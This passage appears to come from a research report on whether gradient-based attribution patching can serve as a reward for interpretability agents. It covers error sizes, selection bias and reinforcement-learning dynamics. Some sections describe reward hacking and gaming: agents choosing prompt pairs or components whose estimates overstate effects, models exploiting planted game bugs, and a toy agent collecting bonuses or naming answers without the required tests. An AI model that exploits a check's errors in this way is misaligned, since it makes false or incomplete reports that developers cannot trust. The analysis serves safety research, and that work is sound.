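The error on the top five heads is a poor guide to false claims of importance, because Zhang and Wang choose those heads by their exact effects, which excludes any head with a large estimate and almost no exact effect. Their comparison of rankings is more informative. On name completion, the ten heads with the largest estimates and the ten with the largest exact effects overlap by 70% to 93%, depending on the model. On factual recall, the overlap is 49% in Gemma-2-2B, 40% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in Pythia-410M. An agent that named the ten heads with the largest estimates as the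 top ten in Pythia-410M would receive full marks from a gradient check, yet about seven of its ten claims would be false. The overlap does not measure how far those heads fell outside the true top ten, so some may have missed it narrowly.

An approximation can rank heads well overall and still make large errors on the most important ones. Among the model and task pairs for which Zhang and Wang report a rank correlation, factual recall in Gemma-2-2B has the highest, at 0.72 (1 means an identical order), but the error on its five most important heads is 51.7%.

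### How errors vary by component, contrast and model

Most heads are far from the top five, and their estimates are usually good. In four models, Zhang and Wang found a median relative error of between 4% and 7% for attention heads. For neurons, the result depends on where the patch goes in:

| Component | Median relative error |
|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4–7% |
| Neurons, patched after the activation function | 4–6% |
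| Neurons, patched before the activation function | 33–35% |
| Whole residual stream | 42–45% |

These figures fit the earlier account of saturation and layer normalisation. Errors were smallest for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits the residual stream into thousands of narrower directions. Across about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, the estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher. This is probably because each feature is a small part of the total activation, so patching it changes the activation only slightly.

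The error also depends on the contrast. For heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4% with a random token in the contrasting prompt, 16.1% with activations from another prompt and 18.3% with zeros in place of the activation. An agent that chooses its own contrast can therefore more than double the typical error without changing the component or the behaviour.

It can be hard to know in advance whether the estimates will work for a given model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions and patched the output of the attention block in selected layers. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they reversed directions in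 the instructions, such as "left" and "right", the estimates for several layers of π0.5 were close to zero or slightly positive, but the exact effects were strongly negative. They suggest that a threshold or saturation effect could explain this but did not test it, and the two models differ in too many ways to show which feature makes the estimates fail.

In earlier work on edges, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between estimates and exact effects. On two of three tasks, however, ranking edges by their estimates was better than an established search based on exact interventions at recovering circuits that researchers had previously found by hand. Estimates can therefore be useful for finding candidates even when they are poor measurements of the exact effects.

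Gradient approximations do not always find faithful circuits. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven language models close brackets in computer code. In preliminary tests, edge attribution patching did not give them circuits with reasonable faithfulness, so they patched attention heads exactly instead. They give no figures for the circuits they rejected, so this is weaker evidence than a published comparison.

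### Concentration and shared sign

An average or total error gives little information about which claims a gradient check misjudges, because it can be small while a few estimates are badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors for neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B added up to only 1.4–1.8% of the total size of the exact effects. This is consistent with the 60.8% in the first table, which covers the five most important attention heads and uses a different output score and different prompts.

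Four components carried 80% of the error in a small demonstration on GPT-2, but it is uncertain how far this generalises. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues replaced the largest estimates in each layer, about 250 of 14,336, with exact effects. This removed only about 6% of the total error on factual recall, 12% on name completion and 35% on subject-verb agreement. Most of the error was therefore in neurons with smaller estimates, and a large estimate is not a reliable sign of a large error.

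Many of these errors have the same sign. In 43–51% of the combinations of prompt and layer that Zhang and colleagues examined in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign. The agreement was stronger for attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after averaging over prompts. The absolute value of the summed errors was 81–96% of the sum of their absolute values, so 90–98% of the total error by size had the same sign.

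Errors that all have the same sign can still understate some components' effects and overstate others. Suppose every estimate is too low by 0.05. A component with an exact effect of 0.20 is then estimated at 0.15, which understates its effect, while a component with an exact effect of −0.20 is estimated at −0.25, which overstates it. If the check requires an effect size of at least 0.22, it would accept the false claim that the second component matters. Such errors systematically favour claims about components whose effects have one sign, for example those that suppress the right answer when patching raises the output score.

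### Errors that recur, and where they do not transfer

Averaging over prompts removes errors that change at random, but it leaves those that recur. To see how much of a head's error recurs across prompts, Zhang and colleagues split 50 groups of prompts for each task into two halves and compared each head's errors between the halves. The correlation ranged from 0.57 for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-8B to 0.81 for factual recall in Qwen2.5-7B. Each comparison covers only about 90 to 140 heads, because they mainly measured heads with large estimates.

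In some cases, these errors are predictable enough to correct. Zhang and colleagues took each head's average error on the first set of prompts and added it to the head's average estimate on 100 new groups of prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without exact tests on the new prompts. They had measured errors for fewer than a fifth of the heads.

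The same correction raised the average error by 52% on name completion in Qwen2.5-7B. It did not clearly reduce the error on subject-verb agreement in either model. The increase on name completion is surprising at first, because the errors in the two halves had a correlation of 0.69, the same as in Qwen3-8B, where the correction did much less harm.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the errors they measured are a biased sample. They ran their exact tests on heads with large estimates, and a head's error on prompts where its estimate is large may differ from its error on other prompts. For example, suppose a head's error is −0.30 on two prompts out of ten and zero on the others, so its true average is −0.06. If only those two prompts have large estimates and receive an exact test, the learned correction is −0.30, and applying it to all ten prompts leaves an average error of 0.24, four times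 the original size. Comparing two halves of the measured errors would not reveal this problem, since the same bias affects both.

Predictions of the error are less reliable without any exact tests on the model in question. A score that Zhang and Wang compute from gradients alone had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with the actual relative error in Pythia-410M.

### Who could learn a recurring error

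The correction on factual recall is direct evidence that a program can learn recurring errors when it has exact effects to learn from. We are only inferring that an agent rewarded on the estimate would also come to exploit those errors.

Unlike the corrector, the agent learns from a reward that contains no exact effects. The reward alone can teach it which claims score well, but not which estimates are wrong. Suppose a head has an exact effect of 0.02 but an estimate of 0.30 on nearly every prompt, and the threshold is 0.10. When the agent claims that this head matters, the check accepts the claim, and training makes similar claims more likely. If the estimate were large on only a few prompts, the check would reject the claim on most of the others, and training would reinforce it less.

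The evidence that errors recur comes from prompts for one task in one model at a time. An agent that investigates a new model after every report would not encounter the same attention head again, but it might still learn to prefer a kind of component or contrast. The median error for neurons patched before their activation function was 33–35% in all three models in which Zhang and Wang measured it, so the typical size of this error appears to carry over between models. Whether a learned preference would increase the agent's reward depends on how often the errors are large enough to get a false claim accepted, which a median does not show.

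Research on a different technique makes the inference more plausible. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to copy from one prompt into another. When training rewarded a larger effect, the method found parts that changed the output more than copying the whole activation did. On a film-review task, copying one learned direction just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of copying the whole activation, across six small models. Training the method to match the effect of the whole activation instead, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. The interventions in these experiments were exact, so the excess was not a gradient error. The method also adjusts a direction inside the model, whereas an interpretability agent writes claims. But the result does show that optimising for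 a large measured effect can select unrepresentative cases even when the measurement is accurate.

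## How selection and training come to favour misjudged claims

When attribution patching only shortlists components for exact tests, overstating a component's effect does little harm. Kramár and colleagues compare methods by how many forward passes they need to find and verify the components with the largest exact effects. An overstated component adds one pass, but an understated one can add thousands, because the search must first test every component ranked above it. They therefore concentrate on missed components.

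A reward without the exact step loses this protection. Suppose the estimates flag 20 components and overstate 5 of them. In a search, the researcher wastes five passes checking those and ends up with 15 real findings. If the estimates are the reward, the agent gets credit for all 20, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which five are overstated. Kramár and colleagues suggest that practitioners might skip verification in some cases, but only if neither false positives nor false negatives matter much to them.

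A few undeserved credits make a score inaccurate. These errors become a systematic bias when a developer keeps the highest-scoring claims, when training makes such claims more frequent, or when an agent that understands the approximation deliberately seeks undeserved credit.

### Selection among honest guesses

Suppose an agent submits 100 claims, each stating that patching some component raises the output score, and the developer keeps the one with the largest gradient estimate. Suppose also that the exact effects are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The excess is the estimate minus the exact effect, which is the approximation error with its sign reversed. Assume it is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and independent of the exact effect.

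The estimates then have a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate averages 2.508 × 1.118 = 2.80. The excess contributes 0.25 of the 1.25 in variance, so with normal distributions, one fifth of any given estimate is excess on average. The winner's excess therefore averages 0.56, and its exact effect averages 2.24.

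The average excess across all 100 claims is zero, and the agent did nothing to favour overstated components. Picking the largest estimate creates the bias, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The harm here is limited, because choosing by exact tests of all 100 claims would have given an average effect of 2.51, only 0.27 more than choosing by estimate. The chosen claim's exact effect has about a 3% chance of being less than half its estimate.

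Syed and colleagues examined an edge whose estimate was overstated. It had the largest positive estimate in their model, so a developer who kept only the top claim would have kept a misleading one.

### When a few errors are very large

The result changes if the same amount of error is concentrated in a few claims. Suppose that 99% of estimates are exactly right, 0.5% are too high by 5 and 0.5% are too low by 5. The standard deviation of the excess is still 0.5. The table compares the average winner in the two cases.

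| Claims to choose from | Normal errors: estimate | Normal errors: exact effect | Concentrated errors: estimate | Concentrated errors: exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 6.1 | 1.1 |

Among 100 claims, there is a 39% chance that at least one is overestimated by 5. Such a claim is nearly always chosen, although its exact effect is typically no better than that of a claim picked at random. Among 1,000 claims, about five are overestimated by this much, and one of them is almost certainly chosen. Searching more widely therefore makes the chosen claim worse while its estimate keeps rising. A developer who looked only at the estimates would think that the wider search had found a better claim.

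Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this contrast. They treat a score as the sum of a true value and an independent error, and study how the average true value of the selected items changes as the score needed for selection rises. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average falls back to that of all items, so selection achieves nothing. If the error has light enough tails, as a normal distribution does, and the true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. The results differ because a very high score usually comes from an extreme error alone when tails are heavy, but usually requires a high true value as well when they are light.

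Even when errors have light tails, selecting for high scores can fail to favour high true values if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for items whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. As the required score rises, the average true value of the selected items goes to zero, because very high scores come more often from mediocre items with large errors than from excellent items with none. Gradient errors can depend on the exact effect in a similar way. When a component feeds a gate that opens fully, the component's exact effect levels off while the gradient estimate keeps growing with the change in activation.

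No published study tests whether the errors of attribution patching are heavy-tailed. They cannot be in the strict sense, because a model has finitely many components and the errors on a finite set of prompts have a maximum. They could still look heavy-tailed over the range in which they occur, which is what matters in practice, but the evidence is mixed. In the GPT-2 demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Among 144 components with normally distributed errors, the top four would account for about 9%, so these errors were far more concentrated unless the demonstration covered only a handful of components. Zhang and colleagues also found that shifting estimates by the median of a sample of errors worked better than shifting them by the mean in all nine combinations of model and task, as one would expect if a few large errors distort the mean.

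In Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues had to replace the 5,664 largest of the 14,336 neuron estimates in each layer to reduce the relative error on factual recall from about 1.8% to 1%. Much of the error was therefore spread over thousands of neurons, which gives some reassurance about selection in that model.

Large overestimates matter for claims of importance, but they are also the errors with the least evidence. An overestimate can be wrong by much more than the exact effect, whereas an estimate that saturation pushes towards zero can hardly be. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Zhang and Wang measured how often large overestimates occur. The normal example is probably too optimistic for some models, but no published work shows that selection on gradient estimates would become worthless.

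Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. If the check only accepts or rejects each claim, an estimate of 6 earns no more than one just above the threshold, so extreme errors lose their advantage. But the agent still receives full reward for every false claim that passes, and extreme errors regain their advantage if the developer ranks reports by total estimated effect.

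### Learning a preference without intent

Selection leaves the agent as it was, whereas reinforcement learning changes which claims it makes. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe step by step. Applied to mechanism claims, one round would run as follows:

1. The agent writes several claims about the same behaviour.
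2. The check scores each claim.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the claim's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the agent's weights so that claims with a positive advantage become more likely and claims with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose the agent is rewarded with the gradient estimate, and names components in the earliest layers half the time and later attention heads the other half. The early components have an average exact effect of 0.10, but the estimate overstates it by 0.20, so they score 0.30 on average. The later heads have an average exact effect of 0.20 with no overstatement, so they score 0.20. Claims about early components therefore score above the group average of 0.25 and claims about later heads score below it, so the update makes the agent more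 likely to name early components, although their exact effects are half as large.

Rad and colleagues derive the size of the update for a choice between two options. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, and splitting the score into its two parts, it becomes:

change in log-odds ∝ p × (1 − p) × (difference in exact effect + difference in excess)

Here p is the probability that the agent makes the choice, and each difference is the average with the choice minus the average without it. In the example, the sum in the last bracket is −0.10 + 0.20 = +0.10. The algorithm uses only this sum, so it strengthens any choice associated with enough overstatement to outweigh a loss in exact effect, whether the choice concerns a layer, a kind of prompt or a way of phrasing claims. This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about gradients and believes every claim it makes.

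The third step removes errors that all claims in a group share. If every estimate on a prompt pair is too high by 0.05, so is the average, and subtracting the average cancels the error. The errors with a common sign that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore affect an agent's training less than their size suggests. But if the reward is a pass or a fail, a shared error can still push some false claims over the threshold. And if each claim in the group comes with its own prompt pair, the errors are no longer shared, and the agent can learn to pick the pairs with the largest errors.

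### Random errors and recurring ones

Research on imperfect verifiers, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, gives some reason to think that training tolerates errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and used unit tests to score its programs. Each time a problem came up, they inverted all the test results for the whole group of answers with a set probability. At rates of up to 20%, the model's average score on new problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with correct results. The uncertainty was larger than that difference, with a 95% interval at the 20% rate that ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

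Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the correct one. At q = 20%, the average advantage is 60% of the correct one, so the updates still point in the right direction on average but are weaker.

Recurring errors don't average out in this way. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a verifier, but the errors of attribution patching do recur across prompts in the models tested so far.

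Plesner and colleagues' experiments with language models as judges come closer. When a four-billion-parameter model predicted whether the programs would pass the tests, the reward it gave kept rising during training, while the true score on new problems peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% with real tests. Each result comes from a single training run, and they did not identify which of the judge's mistakes the trained model exploited. They also cite a 2026 paper by Zhu and Kang that disputes earlier claims that training tolerates noisy rewards and finds that such rewards do harm it.

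Rad and colleagues offer a theory of when an imperfect verifier still works. Let J be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. If J is positive, training drives out incorrect answers, and the verifier's errors only slow this down. If J is negative, incorrect answers take over. In their experiments with a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, the outcome switched at J = 0 under artificial noise.

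A gradient check would probably have a clearly positive J across all the claims an agent might make, but one group of false claims could still pass nearly every time. Suppose the check accepts 90% of true claims, 5% of ordinary false claims and every false claim about a group of overstated components. If a tenth of false claims are about these components, the overall acceptance rate for false claims is 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%, and J is 0.90 − 0.145 = 0.755. But false claims about the overstated components pass more often than true claims, so training favours them. As they replace the ordinary false claims, the acceptance rate for false claims approaches 100% and J falls towards −0.10. Rad and colleagues note that the acceptance rates for both true and false claims can drift during training.

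This takeover can be slow because, in their equations, the share of a rare kind of answer grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that share. With the acceptance rates above, and only true claims as competition, false claims that start at 1% of submissions need about nine times as many updates to reach half as those that start at 10%. A short training run might therefore end before a rare mistake becomes common, but if an agent often names overstated components from the start, that mistake needs far fewer updates to become common.

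### The choices open to an agent

What an agent can learn to prefer depends on which parts of the test it controls. The errors measured so far suggest that each of these choices could matter:

| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Component | Estimates for edges from the embeddings can be far too large, while those for most attention heads are close |
| Granularity | The median relative error is 42–45% for the whole residual stream and 4–7% for attention heads; for neurons it depends on patching before or after the activation function |
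| Prompt pair | A different contrast more than doubled the median error in Gemma-2-2B; on some pairs a component's paths nearly cancel |
| Patch direction | Reversing the patch can turn an accurate estimate into one that is far too small or too large |
| Output score | The KL divergence gives every component an estimate of zero; the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the agent picks |
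| Kind of claim | "This matters" gains from an overstated component, "this does not matter" from an understated one |

With GPT-2 small's 144 heads, ten contrasts, two patch directions and two output scores, an agent can choose from 5,760 combinations for a single behaviour. The errors in their scores are related, so these are not 5,760 independent draws, but the winner's curse can still be larger than with 144 heads alone.

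Some of these choices also change the exact effect. A component that responds only to one name can have a large exact effect on a prompt with that name and almost none on average, and Kramár and colleagues observed a few such cases. An agent that picks the prompt can make a true claim that exact patching on that prompt would confirm, but that is misleading about the component's wider behaviour.

An unusual prompt pair does not necessarily ruin the estimates. Kramár and colleagues also tested attribution patching on two unrelated pieces of text, where the patch disturbs much more than one behaviour, and found it only somewhat less effective at finding important components than with carefully matched prompts. An agent would therefore have to find particular pairs that produce large errors, either by trial and error over many rounds or by working out which pairs are likely to do so.

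### Agents that know how the check works

An agent built on a language model may have learned from its training data that attribution patching is a linear approximation, or it may read the check's code. If it has access to the model under study, it can also patch components itself and compare the exact effects with the estimates.

Even with this knowledge, an agent that only wants a high score has no reason to prefer a false claim to a true one with the same estimate, because both earn the same reward. The knowledge matters more when true claims with large estimates are scarce or hard to find. The agent can then use it to produce large estimates deliberately, for example by choosing a contrasting prompt that pushes a half-open gate's input far past the point where the gate is fully open.

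Zhang and Wang compute their reliability score to flag estimates that need correction, but an agent could use the same score to find estimates worth exploiting. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a similar point about reward models, the neural networks that score outputs during training. Developers can differentiate these networks, so they can calculate in advance which qualities a reward model rewards too much or too little. An agent with the same access could presumably do this too.

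Some evidence from games suggests that current agents look for such flaws without being trained on them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted flaws in text-based games and gave language models a simulated file system where they could find them. Some of the flaws were bugs in the game's source code, which twelve models exploited in 8% to 50% of their runs (35% on average). In separate tests with five models, exploitation was generally more frequent in harder games. Explicitly forbidding it reduced it but did not stop it.

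These results are only an analogy, because none of the tasks involved interpretability and a planted bug is easier to recognise than a nonlinearity inside a neural network. The link with difficulty is still relevant, since an agent is most likely to need a shortcut when a behaviour's real mechanism is hard to find.

### True claims that earn too little

The same pressures discourage true claims about components whose effects are underestimated. The estimate for head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, for example, is 4.4 times too small. If the reward is the estimate, an accurate report about that head earns less than a quarter of what it should, so the agent does better by writing about something else.

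Wang and Huang model this as an agent dividing limited effort among several qualities of its work, with diminishing returns on each. The agent weights each quality partly by its value to the developer and partly by the reward it earns. They prove that the agent then divides its effort differently from how the developer would want. If returns are the same for all qualities, it puts too little effort into any quality that the reward undervalues, even if the evaluation measures that quality.

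Suppose, for example, that two kinds of claims are equally valuable and that returns grow with the square root of effort. The reward credits the first kind at full value and the second at 23%, as with head 4.11. An agent that gives equal weight to the reward and the developer's goals spends 27% of its effort on the second kind instead of half. If the reward makes up 90% of the weighting, that share falls to about 8%. The direction of this result follows almost directly from assuming that agents respond to rewards, so the model is more useful for showing how the loss depends on the weighting than as evidence that the loss occurs.

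If training nearly eliminates an agent's claims about saturated components, those claims could be hard to bring back. Rad and colleagues show that in their model an answer with zero probability never returns, because the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the agent still produces. Correcting the check later would then give the algorithm few such claims to reward. The agent's reports would leave out components that matter without necessarily stating anything false, though the agent might also earn reward for stating that those components don't matter.

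### What limits the effect

Wang and Huang credit a 2022 formal study by Skalse and colleagues with defining and characterising reward hacking. Almost any approximate check can be hacked in principle. If the check ranks two claims in the wrong order, an agent that switches from the better claim to the worse one raises its reward and lowers the true value of its work.

Zhang and Wang's comparison of rankings suggests that such pairs are common. The Kendall rank correlations they report between estimated and exact effects range from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B. Kendall's measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so, ignoring ties, attribution patching misorders between 14% and about 32% of pairs.

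Most of these reversals probably do little harm, because many heads have almost no effect on a given behaviour and it hardly matters which of two such heads ranks higher. On name completion, most of the ten heads with the largest estimates also belong to the true top ten. An agent that submits the components with the largest estimates there will mostly make true claims, and it would have to give up easy rewards to do otherwise. On factual recall, fewer than half of the ten heads with the largest estimates belong to the true top ten, so the same strategy is much more likely to produce false claims.

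The amount of optimisation also matters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023, as Kwa and colleagues recount, that training against a learned reward model eventually lowers true performance if the trained model moves too far from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that study depended on true quality, because the open reward models they tested mostly appeared to have light tails. A developer can reduce the risk of over-optimisation by stopping early or selecting from only a few reports. In the example with concentrated errors, the chance that at least one claim is overstated by 5 is 39% among 100 claims but 8% among 16.

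Developers often add a penalty based on how far the agent's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this may not help if the reward has heavy tails. An agent can occasionally produce outputs with enormous rewards, which raises its average reward without limit while its distance from the original model shrinks to zero. If the reward has light tails, the penalty does limit how far the average reward can rise.

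A developer can also fix the prompt pairs, patch direction, output score and type of component in advance, so the agent chooses only which components to name and what to claim about them. Averaging over many prompt pairs also removes much of the error from cancelling paths. Errors that recur for the same component remain, but an agent can hardly exploit them if the developer changes the model between tasks.

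## What interpretability agents have done under automated checks

A search of preprints and the wider web in early December 2026 found no experiment that trains or selects an interpretability agent on a gradient-based reward. Several projects train models on automatic scores for explanations, but those scores come from running a model and checking its output. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), researchers edit a prompt and record whether the edit changes the model's decision. They then reward the model for mentioning the edited factor if it mattered and leaving it out if it did not. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on similar labels, which record whether an answer depended on information supplied with the question. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations of a reward model against the scores that model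 gives to altered examples. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well an outside reader or program can use it to predict the model's behaviour.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) comes closer to claims about mechanisms. It uses reinforcement learning to find which differences between two versions of a model's weights cause a change in behaviour. Its reward also depends on real outputs, because it scores text that the partly altered model generates.

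Other projects use gradients, but not as a reward. *ADAG* (2026) keeps the neurons with the largest gradient-based scores and automatically describes groups of them, so gradients determine what gets explained but not how well an explanation scores. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues gave agents gradient scores as evidence for predicting the decisions of models trained on hidden rules. The scores raised the agents' accuracy by 3–5 percentage points when the models gave misleading explanations of their decisions or none at all.

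*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes the closest case. A language model explains an answer, receives a list of the five input words with the largest gradient scores, and revises its explanation, for up to three rounds. The scores guide the revisions but are not used to update the model's weights or to choose among several explanations. They are also computed for input words rather than model components.

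### An exact reward with a gradient shortlist

MechRL is the most informative comparison, because its agent sees gradient estimates but receives an exact reward. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, too many for the agent to search, so Khadka ranked them for each behaviour and kept the top 3,000. The ranking used a refined form of attribution patching that takes gradients at five points between the two prompts. The agent starts with all 3,000 edges and has up to 150 steps to remove edges. In one step it can cut up to 30 edges, or every edge that leaves one component. It also sees each edge's estimate and rank, so it could learn to copy the ranking.

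After each cut, the program patches all removed edges with their values from the contrasting prompt, runs the model once and computes the circuit's faithfulness:

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the whole model's, and KL_cut is its value with every edge cut. A circuit that reproduces the model's predictions perfectly scores 1, and an empty circuit scores 0. The value of a circuit with k edges is then:

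value = (1 − k / 3,000) − 5 × max(0, target − f)

The reward for each step is the change in this value. Khadka set the target to the faithfulness of the full shortlist, so the starting value is zero and, apart from a mild discount on later steps, the rewards add up to the value of the final circuit. Removing 150 edges adds 0.05, and each 0.01 of faithfulness below the target subtracts 0.05. On subject-verb agreement, for example, the agent reached 440 edges and a faithfulness of 0.937 after some extra training on that behaviour. The removed edges added 0.85, and the shortfall from the target of 0.97 subtracted about 0.17. The agent can therefore gain reward by giving up a little faithfulness for a much smaller circuit, but the penalty is calculated from the actual loss of faithfulness, not an estimate.

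The gradient estimates still limit what the agent can find. Edges outside the shortlist stay patched, so even a circuit with all 3,000 shortlisted edges has a faithfulness of 0.85 to 1.00, depending on the behaviour. If an estimate badly understates an edge's importance, the edge may be left off the shortlist, and an exact reward can't correct that omission. Khadka left out induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit for it needed a shortlist of about 16,000 edges. Khadka attributes this to the mechanism being spread over many edges, though errors in the ranking could have contributed.

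Khadka proposes removing the shortlist by training another model to predict how each cut would change faithfulness. The agent could then search all 32,000 edges, but it would plan with approximate scores and might learn to favour cuts whose damage the predictor underestimates.

### Whether the circuits are genuine

Khadka ran three tests to rule out circuits that score well without reflecting the real mechanism. On seven behaviours outside the training set, the results were as follows:

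| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Does the circuit contain the components that earlier studies found by hand? | 42 of 44 components, over the six behaviours with named components |
| Necessity | Does the behaviour survive in the full model without the circuit? | Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04 |
| Specificity | Does a random circuit of the same size work as well? | Faithfulness of 0.00 for every behaviour |

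These tests make it unlikely that the agent found an empty trick, but they are fairly easy to pass. The circuits have 480 to 1,175 edges, enough to involve a large share of the model's 156 attention heads and neuron layers. Khadka does not report how many of the 44 components random circuits of that size would contain. The tests also cannot detect unnecessary edges. For gendered pronouns, an exact search that tests edges one by one found a circuit of 67 edges with a faithfulness of 0.94, while the agent's circuit had 390 edges even after extra training. There is good evidence that those 390 edges are sufficient for the behaviour, but probably not all of them are necessary.

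Khadka tested whether the agent had merely copied the gradient ranking by comparing its circuit for each of ten behaviours with a circuit made of the same number of top-ranked edges. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful on nine behaviours, and on the tenth, subject-verb agreement, it became more faithful than the comparison circuit after extra training. Between 30% and 50% of the agent's edges ranked too low to be in the comparison circuit. A random selection from the shortlist would have contained 63–85% such edges, so the agent followed the ranking largely but not entirely. Removing the low-ranked edges made the agent's circuit less faithful on nine of the ten behaviours, but removing edges from a circuit often does that, so the comparison at equal size is better evidence.

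An agent can therefore learn to overrule gradient estimates when its reward is exact, but this agent may not have been correcting approximation errors. An edge may rank low because its estimate is too small, or because it matters only in combination with other edges. In the second case, an exact test of that edge alone would also miss its importance. Khadka did not report exact effects for individual edges, so we cannot tell which explanation is correct.

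An earlier version of the project shows that a policy can inherit the limits of a check even when the check is exact. Khadka trained that version's policy with interventions on attention heads, and it learned to prioritize heads that earlier studies had found to matter when removed alone over those they had found redundant. Khadka considers this correct, which it is for claims about the effect of removing one head. But a reader who wanted to know every head that can perform the function would get an incomplete answer, and the reward would not encourage the agent to find the rest.

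### The right head without a test

The clearest example of an agent adapting to its reward comes from Circuit Detective, a small 2026 hackathon project that its developer describes in *Can an LLM Learn to Investigate Another LLM?*. In the first experiments, the agent, a two-billion-parameter language model, had to find the main induction head in a two-layer toy model. One tool ranked the heads by an induction score without intervening on them. Another ablated a head by replacing its output with zeros and reported how much the behaviour weakened.

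In the first phase, the reward did not require an ablation. After brief training on worked examples and 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the agent's success rate over 48 runs rose from 10.4% to 79.2%. It consulted the ranking in every run but used ablation in only 6.2%. The correct head was always the same, so the agent may also have memorized the answer.

The developer then changed the reward so that full credit required the agent to ablate the head before naming it. A correct answer without an ablation still earned a little credit, which was enough to sustain the shortcut. Over 48 runs, the agent named the right head in 83.3% and ablated something in 12.5%, but it never tested the head it named before answering.

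A stricter version of the reward gave a large bonus for ablation, a severe penalty for untested wrong answers and nothing for untested correct ones. The agent then ablated heads in 95.8% of runs but submitted an answer in only 2.1%. According to the developer, the agent could collect the bonus reliably and had too little reason to submit an answer. This is plausible because GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. If 2.1% of attempts end in a submission, a group of eight has an 84% chance of containing none. When all eight attempts earn the same bonus, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about submitting.

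A later version reached a 97.7% success rate, but that is weak evidence of the agent's ability to investigate, because once it had ablated all the candidates, the environment gave it the next tool to use and the head to submit. Training on worked examples had brought the success rate to 94.9% before reinforcement learning began. When the developer varied the target head at random, the agent learned either to test or to submit, but not to do both in the right order.

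Both failures came from small models, short runs and a simple task, and a more capable agent might behave differently. The case is still relevant to gradient rewards because the induction ranking, like a gradient approximation, takes little compute and involves no intervention. Under a gradient reward, looking up a high-ranking component would earn full credit rather than partial credit. Relying on the ranking did not harm the final answers in the toy model, since the ranking identified the right head. The developer later built a task with a decoy as the top-ranked head, so an agent that relied on the ranking would have failed.

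Explanations in ordinary language can deteriorate in a similar way. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) showed that preference optimisation, which trains a model towards outputs that people or a reward model prefer, can make its explanations less faithful. The paper gives the example of a prompt with an arithmetic problem, a solution sheet and an instruction not to use the sheet. The model explains that it multiplied and then added, yet it gets the answer wrong when the solution is missing from the sheet. The paper attributes the decline to reward models that score explanations but can't compare them with how the model actually reached its answer. A gradient check does use the model's internals, so it leaves less room for unfaithful explanations.

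### Good explanations without experiments

Agents can pass a check without doing the research, even if they weren't trained on a reward. Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits. It chose its own experiments, including activation patching on prompts it wrote, and described what each component does. GPT-5 then matched these descriptions with the published ones.

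The agent did about as well as a baseline in which the same model explained a fixed set of results in a single pass. The agent's extra experiments therefore did little to improve its performance on this check, even when it used them to test and refine its hypotheses.

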